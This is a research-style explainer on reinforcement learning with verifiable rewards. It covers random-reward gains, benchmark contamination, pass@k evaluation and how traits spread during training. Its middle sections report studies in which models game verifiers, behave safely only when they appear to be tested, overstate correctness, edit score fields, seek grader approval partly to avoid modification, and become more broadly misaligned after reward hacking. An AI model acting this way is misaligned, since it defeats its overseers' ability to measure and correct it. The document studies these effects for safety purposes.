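Rewarding outputs by coin toss should have no effect on average, because the log-probability gradients of on-policy rollouts cancel when the reward does not depend on the output. Individual updates still change the model, because some rollouts in each group randomly receive a reward of 1 and others 0. When Shao and colleagues set the probability of a reward to zero, the model did not change. Probabilities of 0.1%, 30% and 70% produced gains similar to those at 50%, but at different speeds.

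The result also depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly performed the same or worse after training with random or wrong rewards. Similarly, two published methods that train with one labelled example or none worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others.

### Why noise helped some models

One explanation is clipping, which restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones and so could strengthen existing behaviors even when the rewards are noise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python in its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before RL, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After RL with spurious rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code.

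This shift can explain only part of the gain. If every answer had contained code and accuracy on those answers had stayed at 60.9%, the overall score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, and that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. According to the paper, random rewards harm an accurate model less because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. This doesn't explain why the model improves, so the improvement must come from something else, perhaps the change in entropy.

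A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

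Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains from spurious rewards to shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models, are consistent with this explanation. Rewards other than the correct one changed the score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

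The Qwen base models score much lower when the test program wraps each question in the official chat template. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could already reach without the template.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty verifiers, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

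### Using random rewards as a probe

Newer experiments suggest that memorised test problems are only part of the explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2-7B checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic word problems, using either correct or random rewards. The checkpoints came from pretraining and from mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused text.

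Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than half a point on average. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%.

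The runs behind that last average varied widely. Four of the eight finished between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the rollouts explains the difference. They trained the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the first checkpoint from mid-training on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times each. On rollouts generated by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points and the later one gained 4.5. On rollouts generated by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. Better rollouts helped both models, but the later model gained more from identical data, so the gains also depended on which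 model was trained.

Another experiment replaced each question in the prompt with random tokens, either alone or with the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the instruction was present. Without it, no evaluation exceeded 23%. Since the training contained no solvable problem, the updates probably strengthened a general way of responding to the instruction. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned nothing deeper than a more reliable way of producing answers it could already reach.

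Random rewards provably carry no information about which answers are correct. But picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses that information, so the averages are the better measure of what random rewards achieve.

### The control a claimed gain needs

A claimed gain from RL should be larger than the gain from random rewards with the same model, prompts, number of steps and settings. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards raised scores more than random rewards did, by 7.7 points on MATH-500 and 5.1 on AIME 2024. These differences only roughly measure what the correct rewards contributed, because the effects of the two kinds of training may overlap.

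Assigning rewards by coin toss also changes which prompts influence training. In a group of 16 rollouts, coin tosses almost always produce mixed rewards, whereas a real verifier gives every rollout the same reward in many groups. Shuffling each group's real rewards among its rollouts would remove this difference. Each condition needs several runs because results with random rewards vary so much.

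A random-reward run on a contaminated benchmark can still produce a large gain, so the comparison also needs problems written after the model's training data was collected, and preferably a second model family. The researcher should test the starting model with the prompt format that suits it best. The way a program reads answers can also matter. When a multiple-choice answer is not in the expected form, Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code searches the text for a letter, while a stricter program would mark the same answer wrong. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of RL's gain on unfamiliar tasks comes from answer format.

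### How a trait spreads

With real rewards, some side effects are systematic. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts that have some trait, such as a phrase, a method or a way of cheating. Let $r_1$ be the average reward with the trait and $r_0$ the average without it. In the simplest toy model, a single logit $u$ controls the trait on every prompt, and one policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes it by

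$$\Delta u=\eta\,q(1-q)(r_1-r_0).$$

The product after $\eta$ is the covariance between having the trait and earning reward. The update doesn't reinforce a trait that never occurs, or one that occurs in every rollout, because the group then has no rollouts without the trait for comparison. To be reinforced, a trait must also correlate with higher reward, but it need not cause the higher reward. The formula assumes that all prompts share the logit. In a real network, an update on one prompt may carry over only partly to another, and a trick that works on a single problem will spread less than one that works on every problem.

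Suppose 5% of rollouts use a shortcut that a faulty verifier always accepts, while ordinary attempts succeed 40% of the time. The shortcut makes up 5% of all rollouts but 11.6% of the accepted ones. If the developer trains a model to match the accepted rollouts exactly, samples from it and repeats, the odds of the shortcut grow by a factor of 2.5 each round:

| Round | Rollouts using the shortcut | Accepted by the verifier | Really solved |
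|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 43% | 38% |
| 1 | 12% | 47% | 35% |
| 2 | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 45% | 67% | 22% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 13% |
| 5 | 84% | 90% | 7% |

The measured success rate doubles while the real one collapses. This example assumes ordinary attempts never improve. If they already succeeded 90% of the time, the first round would raise the shortcut's share only from 5% to 5.5%. The shortcut therefore has less of an advantage when the model learns the task quickly.

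Starting at 0.01% instead of 5% would delay the shortcut by only about seven rounds, if it appeared in the samples at all. Small policy-gradient steps take much longer to reinforce rare traits, because each step shrinks along with $q$. In the one-logit formula, reaching 50% takes about 400 times as long from 0.01% as from 5%.

Harmless traits can spread along with the shortcut. If 80% of the shortcut rollouts and 20% of the others open with the same phrase, the average reward is 0.50 for rollouts with the phrase and 0.41 for those without it. The update then makes the phrase more common even though it has no effect on the verdict.

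### Training on more varied tasks

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for such effects developed by Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers report checking it on several RL pipelines and models. They aim to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of suppressing the traits they produce. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as trying to please the grader.

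If 1,000 updates all concern one task, a skill specific to that task gets 1,000 updates. If the same 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific skill gets only ten, but a strategy that carries over perfectly between tasks still benefits from all 1,000.

*Physics of RL* studies this with a toy model. In each training environment, the model either reasons about how to get reward, with probability $p$, or relies on skills specific to that environment. Its expected reward is

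$$p\,s+(1-p)\,l,$$

where $s$ is the average reward with such reasoning and $l$ the average without it. All three quantities change during training, and updates in one environment partly affect the others. In simulations, reasoning about reward became dominant once there were enough environments. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments this took, and the relationship was close to a straight line when both scales were logarithmic.

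The simulations assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills. If it didn't help, task variety would not strengthen it. Arithmetic and careful checking also carry over, so variety should strengthen them too. The simulations therefore show how reward-seeking could arise, but give little evidence of how likely it is in a real model.

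### Starting rates and hidden motives

A second toy model, from the research group Geodesic, examines how starting probabilities affect the outcome. As in the earlier example with two right answers, when two behaviours earn the same reward, training increasingly favours the one that was more common at the start. If both start equally likely, small batches and a high learning rate can lead different runs to favour different behaviours, depending on which one the model happened to sample in the first few steps.

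Geodesic also considers a faithful approach that works on 80% of tasks and a hack that always works. If the model starts with 19% faithful attempts, 1% hacks and 80% failures, the expected push is 0.121 on the faithful logit and 0.008 on the hack logit, so faithful attempts spread first even though hacks earn a higher average reward. Once those failures are gone and 1% of attempts are still hacks, the push is −0.002 for faithful attempts and +0.002 for hacks. In this setup, a good starting point can delay hacking for a long time, but enough training always leads to the behaviour with the highest reward.

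Motives are harder to separate than actions. Suppose a model completes coding tasks either because it wants to help or because it wants a high score, and both motives lead to the same code during training. Both then earn the same reward, so the one that started out more common becomes even more common. Geodesic's simulated runs had identical success rates in training, whatever the mixture of motives. They differed only on new tasks, where wanting a high score led to failure.

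Geodesic describes these toy models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way. The closest evidence it cites is an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who used SFT to train a mixture of behaviours into a model and found that RL then changed the mixture much as the toy model predicts. Because the researchers created the mixture themselves, the result does not show how common such motives are in ordinary models.

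### Reward-seeking in trained models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for the effect in a production model. They define reward-seeking as forming an idea of what the grader rewards and acting on it. A model might do this because it values approval, or because approval protects some other goal, for example by helping the model avoid modification.

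The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training and fine-tuned each on invented documents, which said that the model's grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Since the documents described both sides' wishes, a general tendency to believe them would not explain a shift towards one side. The test does not show whether a model wants approval for its own sake.

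An attempted replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026), used the same kind of test on Olmo 3 and found no such shift between checkpoints from before and after RL. The replication was a project from a training course, and the two models differ in many ways, including how they were built and trained. Olmo 3 may have seldom reasoned about its grader during RL, which would have left little such reasoning for the updates to reinforce. Together, the two results show that reward-seeking sometimes, but not always, grows during RL.

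Another trait did grow in the same model family. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model remarks that it may be taking a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose after SFT, dropped sharply after DPO and rose again during RL. It roughly doubled between OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which differs only in having about three more weeks of RL. These remarks may have spread alongside some other habit that earned reward, so the doubling does not show that the verifier favoured them.

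### Shortcuts that raise the score

A verifier with a known fault makes it easier to see what RL reinforces. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", that explains a set of examples. The verifier checked only whether the output gave the right label for each example. Models trained with RL stopped looking for rules and listed the labels one by one, which passed the check without solving the task.

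*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested RL training in four environments with deliberate loopholes. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate how correct their answers were, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to change a score field they could edit. In some cases, ordinary performance held steady or improved while these shortcuts became more common. Some shortcuts also carried over into later training or became harder to remove.

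IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes how such exploits began. In some environments, the models found them by chance, earned a reward and then used them more often, much like the 5% shortcut above. In others, such as those with a flawed automatic score, cheating earned rewards from the start and soon became the main strategy.

Learning to exploit a reward can also affect a model's behavior on other tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, became more misaligned on other tests as they learned to exploit their rewards. Some of these models first received documents or prompts about the exploits, so the experiments show what can happen after a model starts cheating, but not how often it would start without such information.

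### Sixty runs from one model

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) removed the outside verifier and let the model choose its own rewards. Qwen3.5-2B answered questions about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas, then rated each answer from 0 to 9 without any criteria. GRPO used the rating as the answer's reward. The reply containing the rating earned a reward only for giving a valid number, so nothing directly encouraged higher ratings.

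Zhong ran this 60 times, each for 600 steps with four groups of 16 rollouts. In half the runs, Zhong simply asked the model to grade its answer. In the other half, Zhong told the model that it was in RL training and could use the rating to shape itself. Within each half, every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

No two runs produced exactly the same behavior. Some models wrote that they had human-like feelings, one wrote as a party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to write that its own answer deserved full marks. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions identified themselves as anything from Llama-3 to a guardian angel of China. Each checkpoint was mostly consistent across questions.

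Chance differences in sampling probably started this divergence, as in Geodesic's simulations, and the set-up made it easy for them to grow. The same network produced the answers and the ratings, so an update that changed its style could also change what it rated highly, whereas a fixed verifier's standards would stay the same. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test which design choices mattered. Many trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious or suffering are poor evidence of either.

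### Changing the prompt during sampling

A developer can also influence what an update reinforces by changing the prompt under which the model samples. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer states in the training prompt that exploiting the reward is acceptable. Without that permission, a model that cheats is also ignoring what the user wants, and the update may strengthen both traits. The permission makes cheating consistent with the instructions, so higher reward is no longer associated with a willingness to disobey. Models trained this way have still learned to cheat, but the cheating did not lead to wider misalignment.

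The method resembles the hints described earlier, but here the developer hopes the bad behaviour will not carry over to prompts without the added text.

Permission to cheat also makes cheating more common in the samples. If permission raised the shortcut's share from 5% to 30% in the example above, one round of training on accepted rollouts would bring it to 52% instead of 12%. The developer then depends even more on the behaviour not carrying over.

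*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a theoretical argument for this kind of intervention, since a reward can only act on motives that appear in the rollouts. A discussion in *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* raises the alternative of making the reward depend on the reasoning as well as the outcome. That would favour principled reasoning if the grader could recognise it, but would also favour reasoning that only looks principled.

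Other evidence suggests that changing the prompt may hide a problem without removing it. Qureshi summarises an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, who tested prompts that gave an innocent explanation for bad behaviour in the training data. The models seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but they often became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the training context. Mixing good data into the bad had a similar result. A model trained on harmful seafood recipes among normal ones behaved well in general but still became misaligned in the setting where it had learned the harmful behaviour. The recipe experiment used supplied text, and training on rollouts sampled from the model might give a different result. A developer who uses inoculation prompts should therefore also test the model on prompts that closely resemble the training prompts, with and without the added text.

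## Measuring what the training taught

A developer can judge a finished run by comparing the trained model with its starting model on pass@1 and on pass@k for a large $k$. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions, because pass@k depends on how success is spread across problems. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any $k$. A model with a 30% success rate on every problem scores 30% at $k=1$ and $1-0.7^{16}$, or 99.7%, at $k=16$. If training turned the second model into the first, pass@1 would rise from 30% to 50%, while pass@16 would fall from 99.7% to 50%.

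To estimate pass@k, an evaluator samples $n$ outputs per problem, with $n \ge k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and averages this quantity over the problems:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. If one of 16 samples is correct, a quarter of the possible sets of four include it, so the estimate of pass@4 is 25%. Substituting the observed success rate of 1/16 into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 22.8%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. The formula above is unbiased but noisy when $k$ is close to $n$. At $k=n=256$, a problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 counts as solved in 63% of evaluations and unsolved in the rest.

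### Starting models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better at $k=1$, but the starting models caught up and passed them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

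| Training steps | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On AIME 2024, another RL-trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the starting model solved those 19 plus four others. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes existing solutions more likely but adds no new ones. But a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs still scored well above its starting model as $k$ grew, so training on a teacher's outputs seems able to add new solutions.

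They also measured the perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) of the trained model's answers under the starting model. It was low, so they infer that the starting model could have written the same answers. This evidence is weak because it covers two problems and because an average can hide one decisive step. A token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 500-token solution by only about 3%, yet in practice the starting model would never find that solution.

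Later studies found similar patterns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after RL, and found that the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and calls the result "decisive". But those percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

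### Lucky guesses

At large $k$, faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024.

Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess and checked the reasoning behind the models' correct answers to the hardest remaining ones. The starting model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in coding, where guessing almost never passes every test. Guessing can inflate both models' scores, but it doesn't explain why the starting models come out ahead.

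### Counting gains and losses separately

A fall in pass@256 doesn't rule out new abilities, because the average combines problems the model has learned to solve with problems it can no longer solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that RL does little to keep pass@256 from falling. A problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost 1. Further updates on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but they can still concentrate probability on fewer solutions and harm performance on other problems.

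Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH problems and tested it on 976 held-out problems, with 256 attempts at each. Before training, the model solved 711 of them. After training, it solved 38 that it had previously missed but failed 152 that it had previously solved.

Some of these changes are sampling noise. If a problem's success rate has not changed and the two evaluations produce $c$ successes between them, the chance that all of them fall in the second evaluation is

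$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}.$$

This is 50% for one success, 3.1% for five and 0.7% for seven. Of the 38 problems gained, 21 had only one success and three had five or more. Of the 152 lost, 32 had at least five successes before training. Noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the large excess of losses must be real. The gains are less certain, since a few problems out of hundreds will reach five successes by chance.

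Chen and colleagues have a second argument that training teaches new abilities. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's, though they ran each method only once. Those updates consist entirely of penalties, so the result fits the earlier evidence that training on failures preserves variety.

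On two of the benchmarks, training from the fifth pass to the twentieth raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A developer who saved checkpoints and measured both numbers would have seen that most of the run was unnecessary.

### Successes where the starting model had none

The best-known evidence for new abilities comes from ProRL (2025), a method for long runs that periodically resets the reference model and the optimizer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises ProRL as showing that prolonged RL let the model solve some problems that the starting model had failed even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains came on tasks where the starting model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Because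 the training data were large and varied, it is hard to tell how the model learned to solve these puzzles.

Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using a programming language that no model had seen, which they made from an old computer game about sorting robots. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles of one type in 128 attempts each, and it learned nothing from training with plain GRPO. They then gave partial credit for each test case passed, and after the model found a few complete solutions, they switched back to a pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. This shows that RL can take a model well beyond what it could find by sampling, although here the model first needed a more informative reward.

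Abdulsalam and colleagues also controlled the pretraining. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time, then used GRPO to reward it for reaching the right final letter. On the 32 hardest test problems, a step-by-step solution exceeded the length limit, and the starting model failed all 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts by merging several steps into one. For example, given rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". The researchers checked every rewrite against the rules, so they could tell these valid shortcuts from invalid ones that happened to give the right answer.

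The merged steps began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single steps after about 12,500. Many studies that found no new abilities stopped training much earlier. Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table above lasted 450 training steps, and the runs in the study of forward and backward reasoning lasted at most 1,000.

The same method worked on an existing language model. After training, Qwen3-4B could simplify logic circuits within 16 attempts in ways that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a test with images in which a model failed mazes with two or more turns when given up to 512 attempts. After RL, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes.

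These results don't show that the starting model had no chance of success. A language model gives every possible output some probability, so "new" can only mean new within a stated number of attempts. After 1,024 straight failures on a problem, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is 0.29%, which corresponds to a pass@16 of at most 4.6%. An improvement from that level to reliable success within 16 attempts is large in practice, whether or not we call it a new ability.

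### Attempts to reconcile the results

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that RL raises pass@128 only when pretraining covered the task thinly and the RL problems lie at the edge of what the model can do. This fits most of the evidence. RL mostly produces narrowing on standard mathematics problems, which pretraining covers heavily, but it produces new successes on invented puzzles.

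*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on the length of the run. Training first reinforces the successful options that the model samples often, which narrows its range. Once those options have almost all the probability, a rare but better option still gets an above-average reward when the model samples it, so it can slowly replace them. As in the earlier examples, this happens only if the rare option succeeds more often than the common one.

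Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO and with only the rollouts whose advantages were negative. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@256:

| Test | Starting model | GRPO | Negative advantages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 40.4% / 97.5% | 60.4% / 97.5% | 59.2% / 100% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.6% / 66.7% | 22.6% / 73.3% | 23.6% / 73.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.4% / 46.7% | 9.2% / 46.7% | 9.5% / 66.7% |

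GRPO didn't lower pass@256 on any of these tests, but the differences are small. One problem is worth 2.5 points on AMC and 3.3 on AIME, so GRPO's gain on AIME 2024 is two problems. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, is six problems, and even that could be partly luck. Training on negative advantages made the model's outputs more varied, and blind guessing on the 16 problems the starting model missed would solve three or four of them in 256 attempts. The table also compares finished models, so it doesn't show any run passing from the first stage to the second.

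Longer training is not enough by itself. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained repeatedly on a fixed set of ordinary mathematics problems, and pass@256 kept falling.

### A comparison with evolution strategies

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether narrowing is specific to GRPO. They compared GRPO, at equal computation, with evolution strategies, the method based on random weight changes mentioned earlier. The first three models below were trained on school mathematics, and their scores are averages over six varied tests. The last was trained on harder problems, and its scores are averages over four mathematics tests. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@32.

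| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0% / 80.2% | 42.9% / 79.9% | 41.5% / 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1% / 78.6% | 47.1% / 77.0% | 45.9% / 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1% / 83.0% | 61.0% / 81.5% | 59.6% / 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% / 77.4% | 52.9% / 78.0% | 49.9% / 78.9% |

GRPO gained more with one attempt, but evolution strategies did better with 32. Since both methods learn from a verifier's rewards, the narrowing in the first three rows must depend partly on how GRPO turns rewards into updates.

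Two of the six tests are multiple-choice, where a high pass@$k$ at large $k$ means little because guessing can produce it. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options, blind guessing would reach 99% within 16 attempts. The smallest Qwen model scored 21.4% on GPQA before training, which is below chance, but its pass@32 was 94.4%. However, leaving out both multiple-choice tests doesn't change the order of the methods at pass@32. Without them, Llama averages 71.5% before training, 70.2% with GRPO and 72.9% with evolution strategies.

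The last row is less convincing. GRPO didn't fall below the starting model there, and one AMC problem accounts for about two thirds of its gap to evolution strategies.

### How far these results apply

Benchmark contamination can make RL appear to add nothing, because a starting model that has memorised a solution will probably produce it at least once in 256 attempts. Much of the evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models, which had probably seen many MATH-500 problems. Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B and on recent coding problems. The answer format also matters, since the starting model's scores rose on every benchmark when Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the output.

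Most of the models in this dispute have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the effect of size is unclear. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that RL builds real reasoning ability at 7 billion parameters but mainly makes sampling more efficient at 32 billion. The evidence for this, RL's shrinking lead over SFT, is indirect.

Frontier systems proved open mathematical conjectures in 2026, so results on small models set no limit on what larger ones can do. But the proofs don't show whether the ability came from pretraining, RL or extensive search at inference time. A proof checker can identify one correct attempt among thousands, so pass@k at large $k$ can matter in practice as well as in research.

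### What a report of a run should state

For others to check its claims, a report of an RL run should give:

- the starting checkpoint, the training prompts and reward rule, and whether the test problems could have appeared in any earlier training data;
- pass@1 and pass@k for the starting and trained models, with the number of samples per problem, the prompt format, temperature, length limit and rule for reading answers;
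- the number of test problems, how many the model gained and lost, and how many correct samples lie behind each change;
- the score that guessing would reach at the largest $k$, and how many correct answers to the hardest problems had sound reasoning;
- the number of separate runs and the spread of their results, including runs that collapsed;
- the number of rollouts and updates, the total computation, and any hints, partial credit or teacher outputs;
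- results from random rewards and from SFT on filtered outputs, with the same prompts and a similar budget;
- scores on unrelated tasks before and after training.
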